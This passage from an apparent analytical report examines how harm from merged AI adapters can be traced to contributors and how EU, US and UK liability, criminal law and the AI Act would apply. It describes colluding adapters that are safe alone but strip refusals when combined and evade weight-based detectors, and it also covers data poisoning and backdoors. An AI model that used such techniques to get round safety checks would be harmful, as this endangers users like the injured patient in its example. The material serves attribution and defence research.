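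The opposite mistake is to read too much into a match. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen. The group's analysis then went offline, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could repeat it. People argued about the 0.927 for days before anyone compared it with the scores for unrelated models, which ranged from roughly 0.3 to 0.7.

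Some measures hardly separate related models from unrelated ones. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven separately trained models represent the same 200 inputs internally. Every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, although an earlier method used 0.5 as the upper limit for unrelated models. In a related test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 against the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version. This is probably because models trained on similar data learn similar representations. Models from two contributors who used the same public datasets could look related for the same reason.

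### Whether joint training leaves a link

An investigator could infer much more about authorship and intent from proof that somebody had trained two adapters together. Such proof would rule out an accidental interaction between adapters made by strangers, and it would be strong evidence against a contributor's claim that an attacker had exploited their finished file.

A brief search of the literature turned up no study that tests for such a link. The idea might work, because each training step in Ding's method adjusts both adapters at once, partly based on how the pair behaves together. Each adapter's final weights therefore depend on the other adapter, and some trace of that dependence may survive.

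Investigators can start by measuring the similarity between the two sets of changes, but high similarity can have innocent causes. Kawamoto and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.424 between adapters from separate training runs on the same image model and task. They argue that such runs initially move in a common direction because they start from the same weights. Between adapters for different tasks on the same model, the average was 0.014. A cosine similarity of 0.3 between a style adapter and a mathematics adapter would therefore be unusual, but two honest contributors might produce it by including the same general instruction data in their training.

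Work on single adapters suggests that weights retain information about training. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that adapters can be perfectly separated by type of training objective using only their weights. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 100% accuracy in recognising new backdoored adapters across three model families.

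Ding's colluding adapters were harder to recognise. PEFTGuard, a detector that examines weights, consistently classified both as benign. SafeLoRA, which compares an adapter's changes with a direction associated with safety, mostly placed them between an ordinary adapter and an openly harmful one, but the gaps were too small to be useful. PEFTGuard's training data included no colluding adapters, so a detector trained on them might do better.

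To test for joint training properly, researchers would need many pairs of adapters trained together and many trained separately on similar data. They would also need pairs in which they had built one adapter to exploit another that was already finished. In those pairs, only the exploiting adapter could carry a trace of its partner. A test that mistook these pairs for jointly trained ones would implicate whoever made the first adapter, even though they knew nothing about the exploit.

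### Tracing harm to training data

An investigator who obtains a contributor's training data can look for the examples that led the model to misbehave. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) record the model's internal state just before it begins to answer, and the direction in which that state would have to move to make the answer more likely. They do this for the harmful answer and for every training example. The training examples whose records most resemble those of the harmful answer are the most likely sources.

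Researchers fine-tuned three chat models on ordinary instructions mixed with a small set of planted examples. At least 98% of the 100 examples their method ranked highest were planted, both for harmful answers and for backdoors. The best results from the earlier methods they tried were 56% for harmful answers and about 10% for backdoors.

That method needs access to the model's internals, but CodeTracer, the system presented in *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026), needs only the training data and the bad output. It investigates insecure suggestions from code-completion models. A language model describes what is unsafe about the suggestion, CodeTracer searches the training files for similar code, and a language model judges whether each match contains the same flaw. In most of the experiments, the system had to find 20 planted examples among 80,000 clean files.

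This kind of tracing could clear the contributor who trained a harmful adapter. Gao and colleagues assume that the attacker plants code in public repositories and waits for somebody else to train on it, so whoever trains the model is a victim. If the examples behind the adapter came from a public dataset, the investigator would next ask who put them there.

A contributor can also hand over a cleaned copy of the data, and it is difficult to check that copy by repeating the training. CodeTracer looks for the flaw that appeared in the output, so it would probably miss harmless-looking examples that an attacker had selected for their side effects. Both methods trace one model's behaviour to one body of training data. Neither study covers a harmful answer that comes only from W, where the data for D1 and D2 may belong to two different people.

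### When only the outputs survive

Some investigations begin with a harmful text, such as a phishing email, and no access to the model that produced it. In *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?*, Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue that even an unlimited supply of text may not identify the model. They represent a model by the set of all texts it can produce. If two models can both produce every text that the investigator has, the investigator cannot use those texts to tell the models apart.

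Cebrian and colleagues' simplest example uses texts made only of the letter x. One model can produce strings of any length, and each of the others has a maximum length. If the longest string so far has 50 letters, it could have come from the unlimited model or from one that stops at 50. A longer string would rule out the model that stops at 50 but leave others with higher limits. They argue that fine-tuning creates the same problem, because somebody can always make a narrower model that still produces everything seen so far.

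Investigators can in principle identify a model if there are finitely many candidates and they differ in which texts they can produce. Identification can fail if two candidates can produce exactly the same texts but with different probabilities. Real language models are close to this case, since they usually give at least a tiny probability to almost any text.

The proof is less discouraging in practice because it allows the texts to arrive in any order, regardless of how probable each one is. In an ordinary large sample, a model that prefers a certain phrase will usually produce it more often, and an investigator can use that difference in frequency. Nikolić and colleagues get good results from outputs because they choose the prompts and compare the model with a short list of candidates.

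The number of candidate models is a more practical obstacle. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that the number of possible source models doubles about every six months, even counting at most one new fine-tuning dataset per model. Merging adds many more, because every choice of coefficients gives a different model. They estimate that the fastest supercomputer could compare a text of 100,000 tokens with every known model in minutes, so computing power is not the main difficulty for a single incident. But the text would probably score similarly under a base model and its many close derivatives. An investigator who has only the text will often learn more from records of where it came from, such as a deployer's logs or the sender's account.

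## Who pays for the harm

Someone injured by a composed model may be able to get compensation without learning who made the model unsafe. In the European Union, the simplest claim is against the composer, and its outcome depends mainly on how the finished model behaved. A claim against a contributor is harder because the injured person has to rebut the contributor's innocent explanation.

Suppose the clinic firm from the earlier example has merged a medical adapter and a Spanish adapter at full strength. A patient who takes blood thinners asks the chatbot how to make up for some missed tablets, and the reply gives a dangerously large dose. She suffers internal bleeding, and her treatment and lost wages come to €100,000. Investigators replay her question on the base model, by itself and with each adapter separately, and every reply is to call her doctor. Only the composed model's reply includes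 a dose. No court appears to have ruled on a case like this, so a judge might disagree with any analysis of how existing law applies.

### Causation, defect, fault and foreseeability

The patient can prove causation fairly easily. If either adapter had been missing, the chatbot would have sent her to a doctor, so each adapter passes the but-for test.

Contributors have much more room to dispute the other parts of a claim, so plausible deniability is mostly a defence about defect, fault and foreseeability. A defect is a failing in a product, and each contributor can point out that their adapter was safe when tested alone. Fault is a failing in someone's conduct, either intent to harm or carelessness, and each can say that they trained and tested their adapter as any sensible person would. Foreseeability is about what a reasonable person would have expected, and each can say that they had never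 heard of the other adapter.

Some laws make a seller pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the seller took every care. Lawyers call this strict or no-fault liability. It removes the dispute about fault, but the patient still has to prove a defect, and arguments about foreseeability can return when a court decides what counts as a defect.

### When the European rules apply

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, is a no-fault law of this kind. It covers products that a business first supplies or puts into use in the EU from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive continued to cover only products supplied before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The EU corrected the wording in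 May 2026.

Each EU country has to write a directive into its own law, and many governments have been slow. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith from less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and twelve other countries had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026).

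The counts conflict. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (November 2026) lists only Hungary and Croatia as complete and puts Lithuania among the countries that have only started. Reed Smith is probably right about Lithuania, since it cites the Lithuanian act by number. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although the responsible department had said it would meet the deadline.

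A patient in a country that is late in adopting the directive would probably have to sue under the older national law, because a directive does not by itself create duties between private parties. Lawyers have long disputed whether software counts as a product under the 1985 rules. Great Britain still has a version of those rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) reports that the Law Commission proposed extending them to software and AI systems in October 2026, but the Commission's final report is not due until late 2027.

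### The claim against the composer

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, mention AI systems by name and treat their developers as manufacturers, whether the system runs on the user's device or on a remote server. The clinic firm is therefore very likely the chatbot's manufacturer. If it had sold the merged model to a hospital that offered it to patients under the hospital's own name, the hospital would probably count as a manufacturer too.

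The directive covers the patient's injury, as well as medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. Lost profits, privacy breaches and discrimination do not qualify by themselves, so a company whose composed model leaked its customer list would have to sue under some other law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose is very probably defective, and an on-screen warning would not be enough to change that. Under the recitals, listing a defective product's possible side effects does not by itself make it safe.

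The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive allows a court to presume some of this:

- It presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if there was an obvious malfunction.
- It presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes.
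- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. A wrong answer about tablets, given fluently and confidently, is not as obvious a malfunction, so the patient would do better to rely on technical complexity. She would not have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case hard to prove. The firm could try to rebut any of the presumptions.

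None of this requires the patient to show that anyone sabotaged the model. Proving sabotage wouldn't reduce what the firm owes her either, because under European Union rules a third party's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when the product was also defective. The recitals give the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness. The patient's own carelessness could reduce her compensation, for instance if she ignored her doctor's written instructions.

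### The base model's publisher

The patient might also consider suing the company that published the base model, since it probably has the most money. That company would answer that its model refused to name a dose and that the clinic firm changed the model.

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, a German trade article about the draft law, suggests that training an AI on one's own data could qualify.

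A merge that turns a general model into a medical chatbot and removes its refusals would probably qualify as well, although the first condition is open to dispute. The publisher of a popular base model surely expects people to add adapters, and its risk assessment may mention this. The merge would still usually be outside the publisher's control, because a publisher does not consent to a combination just by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

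Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. That would be difficult after a merge, which usually changes weights in many layers. The modifier would have a better argument if the base model had given the same dangerous answer before anyone added an adapter.

### The claim against a contributor

Under European Union product liability rules, if a defective component makes a finished product defective, the makers of both are liable, provided the product's maker integrated the component or agreed to its integration. A component can be any item, tangible or not. A contributor might argue that an adapter is a file of numbers and therefore mere information, which the recitals exclude, but the definition probably still covers it.

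However, the component itself has to be defective, and each adapter behaves safely alone. The patient's best reply is that courts must also consider the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the component. An adapter is made to be combined with other weights, so testing it alone on the base model does not fully test its safety.

Even in a no-fault claim, contributors could argue that nobody could have expected their component to be combined with this particular one. The test is objective, so an attacker's secret plan to have people combine two adapters may not be enough to make the combination foreseeable. A model card that recommends using them together would be much better evidence, so public documentation may matter more than what the contributor privately knew.

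A component maker also has a defence if it proves that the defect in the finished product is attributable to that product's design, or to instructions from the finished product's maker. This defence seems to fit adapters well. The Spanish adapter's contributor would argue that the clinic firm chose the other adapter and set both to full strength, and that the Spanish adapter works safely with every other adapter.

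The firm could respond by swapping in an independently trained Spanish adapter at the same settings. If the dangerous answer disappears, the design alone is not to blame. The medical adapter's contributor would face the same test. The contributors would have to prove the defence, so doubt about what caused the defect would count against them.

Another defence is that the defect probably did not exist when the contributor supplied the component. An unaware author who released an adapter before the attacker released theirs could argue this quite convincingly, but so could an attacker who released one half of a pair and held back the other.

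### When the contributors are hobbyists

Most of these arguments don't arise if the contributors are hobbyists. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and uploading such software to an open repository does not count as supplying it to the market. If a company builds the software into a commercial product, the recitals make the company, rather than the software's author, liable for defects in the software.

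A maker who gives a file away is not automatically exempt. A business can supply a free product in the course of a commercial activity, and the European Union treats software as commercial if people provide personal data in exchange for it and the supplier uses that data for other purposes. A company that releases a free adapter to attract paying customers might therefore be liable. The licence also matters. The recitals describe open-source software as software that anyone may use, change and redistribute, but some well-known base models have licences that restrict their use.

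If anonymous hobbyists made both adapters, the patient would realistically be left with these defendants:

- the clinic firm, as manufacturer of the chatbot;
- if the firm is outside the EU, the importer or the firm's authorised representative, or, if there is neither in the EU, a business that handles at least two of storage, packaging, addressing and dispatch;
- a distributor that fails, within a month of her request, to name a liable business in the EU or its own supplier.

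The last of these is unlikely to help her against a registry. An online platform can be liable in the same way as a distributor, but only if it lets consumers buy from traders at a distance and leads an average consumer to believe that it or someone under its control supplies the product. A registry that hosts free files under their uploaders' names doesn't fit that description well. A registry that sold a ready-made chatbot under its own name would fit it better.

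Even if the exemption covers a hobbyist who deliberately caused the injury, the patient could still sue under national laws on fault, which the directive leaves in place. She would have to find the hobbyist and prove fault by the ordinary national standard, which often means a high degree of probability.

### Getting the records

A court in a civil case can force people to hand over records that investigators could not get by asking. Once the patient shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as necessary and proportionate. The clinic firm could have to hand over the merge configuration, the original component files, safety tests and the log of her conversation. It may also have to compile documents that do not yet exist. If it refuses, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective.

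Third parties hold most of the records that would distinguish an attacker from an unaware author. The registry has the login details, and the contributors have the training files. The directive leaves third-party evidence to national law, and Germany has gone further than the directive requires. A&O Shearman explain that a German court can order disclosure from people outside the case, including suppliers, software providers and public authorities.

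A judge might order a German supplier to produce the training records for an adapter even though nobody has sued it, which could help attribution considerably. Third parties can refuse on the same grounds as witnesses, including to protect their trade secrets, but may face penalties if they refuse without good reason. Their refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective. German courts can also have an independent expert examine source code or training data, with only the other side's lawyers allowed to see the results at first. A contributor could then show, without revealing their data to a competitor, that they had trained their adapter alone.

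A court order is of little use against someone who is unidentified or beyond the court's reach, and it cannot recover logs that nobody kept.

### Dividing the bill

When several businesses are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full €100,000 from any one of them. Under this rule, called joint and several liability, she does not have to divide the harm between two adapters that were both necessary to cause it. A business that has paid can then seek repayment from the others (recourse) under national law. The directive contains no method for calculating the shares.

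The clinic firm may have given up its right of recourse in advance. A company that builds software into its product can agree not to recover compensation from the software's supplier if that supplier is a small or very small business. Such an agreement cannot reduce what the patient receives, because no contract can limit liability towards an injured person.

The patient's right to compensation may expire before anyone identifies a contributor. She has three years to sue, starting when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the business that could be liable. A commercial contributor who uses a false name can delay the start of those three years. But the patient's right to compensation generally ends ten years after the product came onto the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless she has already sued.

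*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "many hands" problem, familiar from other complicated organisations, in which so many people contribute to a system that blame is easily shifted or lost. The paper distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Joint liability works well for compensation as long as one solvent defendant remains, but it doesn't establish which adapter to withdraw or which account to close.

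### Component parts in American law

American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts look to the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law by judges, lawyers and scholars that has no force unless a court adopts it. Section 5 makes the commercial seller of a component liable for harm from a finished product if the component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

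The reasoning behind the section favours contributors. If the seller of a sound component had to answer for somebody else's design, it would have to inspect products it did not help develop. On that reasoning, a contributor who uploads an adapter and never hears from the composer has a good defence. One who helped the clinic firm choose the coefficients, or wrote a merge configuration for it, might have participated substantially. It is less clear whether publishing an example that thousands of strangers can copy counts as substantial participation.

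The Supreme Court considered a related problem in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had sold the US Navy pumps, turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos parts to work. Much of the asbestos came from other companies, and two sailors exposed to it developed cancer. The manufacturers argued that they were not responsible for parts they hadn't supplied. The sailors' families argued that the manufacturers had a duty to warn whenever the danger was foreseeable.

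The Court chose a rule between these positions. A manufacturer must warn users if its product requires a part, the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous in its intended use, and the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger. A product counts as requiring a part if the manufacturer directs people to add it, if the original part will need a similar replacement, or if the product is useless without it.

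An adapter requires a base model in this sense, but it does not usually require a second adapter unless the model card tells users to load both. An attacker who wrote such a card, knowing what the pair would do, would meet every condition of the rule, while an unaware author would meet none of them for the second adapter. *DeVries* is a maritime law decision, however, and state courts do not have to follow it.

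### Whether an American court would call the model a product

Strict product liability applies only to products. Under the *Restatement*, a product is mainly a tangible thing sold commercially, but other items qualify if their distribution and use are similar enough.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also let the mother pursue Google as a component manufacturer. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

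The clinic patient could rely on *Garcia*, but the firm would reply that her injury came from the words of the chatbot's answer. She would do better to describe the defect as the loss of the model's refusals, which is a failure in how the firm built the chatbot. A hobbyist contributor would have another defence, because strict liability applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing such products.

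California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The clinic firm could not argue that the chatbot acted on its own, but it could still present evidence about whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else was at fault. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would define AI systems as products.

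### The same injury in the four authorship cases

Under the European rules, the patient can probably recover her €100,000 from the clinic firm, no matter who made the adapters. The case about who made them determines whether she or the firm can also recover from a contributor.

If one person made both adapters and published them from two accounts, that person intended the harm and is liable for all of it. Until somebody links the accounts, the court sees two contributors who each have an innocent explanation. Once they are linked, the defence that a stranger built the other half fails.

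If two authors acted by agreement, American law would treat them as acting in concert and hold each liable for the whole injury, even if one of them did very little. A person can also be liable for knowingly giving substantial help to someone else's wrong. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a burglar's partner liable for the death of a man he killed during a break-in. She had not been at the scene, but she had kept the books for his stolen goods, and the court inferred from years of such work that she knew she was helping a criminal enterprise.

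A judge could draw a similar inference from two contributors who repeatedly published adapters that fit together and promoted each other's files. A single pair of adapters that fails when combined would be much weaker evidence. A registry that merely hosted both files would probably not be liable for helping them. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by offering the attackers' organisation the same services as everyone else.

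If an attacker exploits an adapter whose author didn't know about the vulnerability, the attacker is liable and the author normally is not. The adapter was a necessary cause of the harm, but the author had no reason to foresee that a stranger would deliberately misuse it. The author could be liable if somebody had reported the problem and the author had kept the adapter online without a warning.

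If the combination was an accident, neither contributor was at fault, so neither would normally owe anything under a fault-based law. The patient could still win compensation from the clinic firm if it was careless, for example by never testing the merged model. Otherwise, she might have to bear the loss herself in a country or state without strict liability for software.

A court may be unable to tell which of these cases it faces. In the earlier invented example, a failing pair that came to light through an incident had a 62% chance of being malicious. Suppose that in half of the malicious pairs both contributors are guilty, and in the other half one has exploited the other, with each equally likely to be the attacker. Each contributor then has a 46.5% chance of being guilty (31% + 15.5%). At least one of them is probably guilty, but a court that requires a probability above 50% could not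 find against either.

### Why *Summers* and *Sindell* do not solve the problem

American courts have sometimes helped an injured person who could not prove which defendant was responsible. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and one of them hit him in the eye, but he could not prove which one. The Supreme Court of California held each man liable unless he could show that he had not caused the injury.

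In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court considered DES, a drug women had taken during pregnancy and their daughters blamed for cancers many years later. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and Judith Sindell could not identify the maker of her mother's tablets. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it could not have made those tablets.

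Both decisions deal with uncertainty about who caused the harm. In *Summers*, only one hunter's shot hit the eye, and one company's tablets would usually have been enough to harm Sindell. In the clinic case, the investigators know that both adapters caused the injury. They don't know whether either contributor did anything wrong, whereas both hunters had been careless and the DES companies had all sold the same drug.

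Shifting the burden of proof, as in *Summers*, would make a contributor prove their innocence even when there is no evidence that they were at fault. A court that did this could make an unaware author pay for an attacker's work, although the argument for it is stronger in the 46.5% example, where one of the two contributors is probably guilty. Dividing damages by market share would be even stranger, because an unaware author whose Spanish adapter had 90,000 downloads would pay nine times as much as an attacker whose medical adapter had 10,000.

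The two cases might still help with a different gap in the evidence. If the clinic firm had lost its records and investigators could not tell which of two known malicious adapters had gone into the merge, the patient would be in much the same position as the injured hunter.

### Whether the composer should pay

The case for making the composer pay is strong. The composer chose the components and coefficients, was the only party that could test the composed model before release, and earned money from the result. It can also buy insurance and include the cost in its prices, which a patient cannot do. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing liability on whoever could avoid an accident most cheaply. This will usually be the composer, because the contributors did not know what their files would be combined with.

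The main objection is that the composer could not have found the flaw. In a fault-based claim, this is a good defence if true. The European Union allows a narrower defence, for defects that were impossible to discover given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Courts measure this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a small firm's lack of expertise isn't enough. Countries may also depart from the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

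The strength of the objection depends on the attack. Ding's composed Llama model gave harmful answers to 60.5% of the requests in a public test set. If the clinic firm had sent that model ten of those requests, chosen at random, the chance of seeing no harmful answer would have been about one in 11,000. A firm that tested only the separate adapters therefore cannot fairly say that the flaw was undiscoverable. Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor with a secret trigger, however. In that case, the reason to make the composer pay for the unavoidable loss is that it can spread the cost.

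Strict liability would also discourage some useful work. Small firms might stop using strangers' adapters, or buy complete models from large companies, even where the risk is low. That loss may be acceptable for medical software, but it is harder to justify for a program that writes birthday poems. The directive already excludes many trivial cases by limiting no-fault claims to injury and damage to property or private data.

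The attacker may also never be found. Once the clinic firm has compensated the patient, she has little financial reason to learn who made the adapters, and the firm has one only if it expects to get its money back. If an investigation costs €60,000 and has a 10% chance of leading to someone who can repay the €100,000, the firm would recover €10,000 on average, for a net loss of €50,000. It would probably replace the adapters and leave the investigation to the police.

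## What prosecutors must prove and what regulators require

The patient in the clinic case could win compensation without anyone learning who had made the adapters. But a prosecutor has to charge a particular person and prove beyond reasonable doubt what that person knew or intended. Regulators mostly avoid this problem by imposing duties on companies before anything goes wrong, but few of those duties apply to the people who publish adapters.

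### American law: intended damage

The main American computer crime law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is section 1030 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Under subsection (a)(5)(A), a prosecutor must prove that the defendant:

- knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command;
- intentionally caused damage to a protected computer by doing so;
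- had no authorization to cause that damage.

The transmitted file does not have to be harmful by itself. An adapter counts as information, and showing that it passed every safety test does not rebut the charge, because the charge depends on what the contributor intended it to do.

Damage is harder to prove. The Act defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A contributor could argue that the clinic firm's computer worked properly, since it ran the merge the firm had ordered, and that the merged model was new and so had not lost any refusals. The prosecutor could reply that the damaged system was the firm's chatbot service. That reply is stronger if the merged model replaced an earlier chatbot that refused dangerous requests.

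The contributor might also argue that the firm authorized everything by downloading the file. But the firm agreed to install an adapter for Spanish conversation, not to sabotage. No court appears to have decided either point for a merged model.

If the prosecutor overcomes these objections, a first offence carries up to ten years in prison when it causes one of several listed harms, including physical injury, interference with someone's medical care, and losses of at least $5,000 in a year. The maximum is twenty years if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious bodily injury.

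The Act also punishes people who damage a computer recklessly or by accident, but only if they intentionally accessed it without authorization. A contributor who uploads a file to a registry does not access the composer's computer, so a merely careless contributor commits no offence under these provisions. The prosecutor therefore needs evidence of intent, such as a log showing that the contributor tested the two adapters together and saw the refusals fail before uploading them. A message urging the clinic firm to combine them would help show that the contributor wanted the failure to reach someone else's system.

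### Proving an agreement

Section 1030 also covers attempts and conspiracies. Under the general federal conspiracy law, section 371 of the same title, prosecutors must prove that two or more people agreed to commit a federal crime and that at least one of them took a step towards it. The crime does not have to succeed, so prosecutors could bring charges even if nobody had merged the adapters yet.

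An agreement can be unspoken, and a jury can infer it from what people did. But knowing that someone else will misuse a product is usually not enough to prove one. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Supreme Court held that suppliers of sugar, yeast and cans had not joined a conspiracy of illegal distillers merely by knowing how the goods would be used. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conspiracy conviction of a drug company that had kept selling a small-town doctor far more morphine than a legitimate practice could use.

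The Court distinguished the cases partly because sugar has many innocent uses and morphine is a restricted drug. A mathematics adapter is more like sugar. A contributor who hears that a stranger is misusing it has probably not joined a conspiracy, but one who retrains it to fit the stranger's adapter probably has. The most useful evidence would be messages, payments and files that the two exchanged before publication.

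### British law: a series of acts and an article

Section 3 of the United Kingdom's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes it a crime to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer. The person must know that the act is unauthorised, and must either intend to impair the computer's operation, a program or the reliability of data, or be reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years.

An "act" includes a series of acts and causing someone else to act, and the offender does not need to have a particular computer in mind. Prosecutors could therefore treat two uploads made months apart and the merge that followed as one course of conduct.

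The composer's consent is again the difficulty. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, a guide for prosecutors in England and Wales, cites *DPP v Lennon* (2006), in which a teenager had sent his former employer about five million emails. Each email was harmless on its own, and a company with an email address normally consents to receiving emails. The court held that this consent did not cover emails sent to disrupt the system. A composer's consent to install an adapter may have a similar limit, but the prosecutor would still have to prove the contributor's purpose.

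The recklessness rule is of limited use to prosecutors, because a contributor who honestly believes that composers are free to use the file doesn't know that anything is unauthorised, however careless the testing was.

Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply an article intending that someone will use it to commit, or assist in, one of the Act's main offences. It also criminalises supplying an article believing that such use is likely. The maximum sentence is two years. Under section 3A(4), "article" includes any program or data in electronic form, although the guidance for prosecutors states that the Act does not define the term. An adapter therefore qualifies, and because the section covers assistance, one member of a colluding pair can be enough.

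The Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that the second version of the offence requires belief, not just suspicion. It tells them to judge whether criminal use was likely by considering whether somebody developed the article solely for crime, whether many people use it legitimately, and how its use in the offence compares with its original purpose. Ding's mathematics adapter would look innocent on most of these points because it does improve a model's mathematics. A message about how a partner planned to use the adapter would be much better evidence of belief than the adapter itself.

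Sections 3 and 3A also require an actual or intended offence against a computer. Someone who loads both adapters on their own machine to get a model that never refuses has authorised everything as the machine's owner, so prosecutors would have to look for a crime in what that person did with the answers. The American law has the same limit.

### The Budapest Convention: what a tool is mainly for

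The Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001, requires member countries to create offences of this kind. Article 6 covers making or distributing a device, including a computer program, that is "designed or adapted primarily" for committing certain computer crimes. The supplier must also specifically intend that somebody will use it to commit one of those crimes.

According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters decided against covering only tools made exclusively for crime, because prosecutors could hardly ever have proved that a tool had no other purpose. They also decided against covering every device, because only the supplier's intent would then have distinguished a crime from a lawful sale. They compromised on an objective test that usually excludes tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

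This is the hardest of the three laws to apply to a composition-only vulnerability, because a colluding adapter has a real lawful use. Section 3A of the British Act is easier to apply because it resembles the version the drafters rejected, in which intent can make an ordinary article criminal.

A prosecutor in a country that follows Article 6 closely could argue that the two adapters are one device, or that the contributor adapted an ordinary file mainly for the attack. Training records might support the second argument if, like Ding's, they included harmful material that a mathematics adapter does not need.

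Someone who made neither adapter could also be liable. "Making available" includes compiling links that help people obtain such a device, so a page that directs composers to both files might count. Tools for authorised security testing are exempt, but a contributor who claims to have been doing research would need to show who authorised it.

### The four authorship cases under one statute

The American statute gives a fairly clear answer in each of the four authorship cases once the facts are known, assuming that a court accepts the loss of refusals as damage:

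| Who made the adapters | Result under section 1030 |
|---|---|
| One author with two accounts | Guilty of the main offence, but not of conspiracy, because nobody can conspire alone |
| Two authors by agreement | Both guilty of conspiracy, whichever adapter had the larger effect |
| One attacker exploiting an unaware author | The attacker is guilty of the main offence, and the author is not guilty because they intended no damage |
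| Nobody intended the failure | No offence under (a)(5)(A), however badly the patient was hurt |

The prosecutor must prove which explanation is true. In the earlier invented example, there was a 31% chance that both contributors were guilty, a 31% chance that one had exploited the other, and a 38% chance of an accident, so no court should convict either of them.

Suppose investigators then find that both accounts used the same private email address, and that this is 100 times more common when both contributors are guilty than in the other cases. The chance that both are guilty rises to 3,100 / (3,100 + 31 + 38), or about 98%. Criminal courts don't define reasonable doubt as a percentage, but this one account record is far stronger evidence than any test of the weights could provide. It still doesn't show whether one person or two ran the accounts, so the prosecutor would be wise not to rely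 on a conspiracy charge alone.

### What the AI Act requires of each party

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, whether or not anyone finds an attacker. Under the rough test in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations.

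Providers must keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had power to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

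The publisher of a popular base model is normally a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider is the developer who uploads a model to an online repository, rather than the company that hosts the repository. Someone who contributes an adapter will almost never qualify as a provider, because an adapter takes little computing power to train and cannot generate anything without a base model.

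Even the base model's documents may be missing, because the Act exempts most providers of free and open-source models from both documentation duties. These providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this category.

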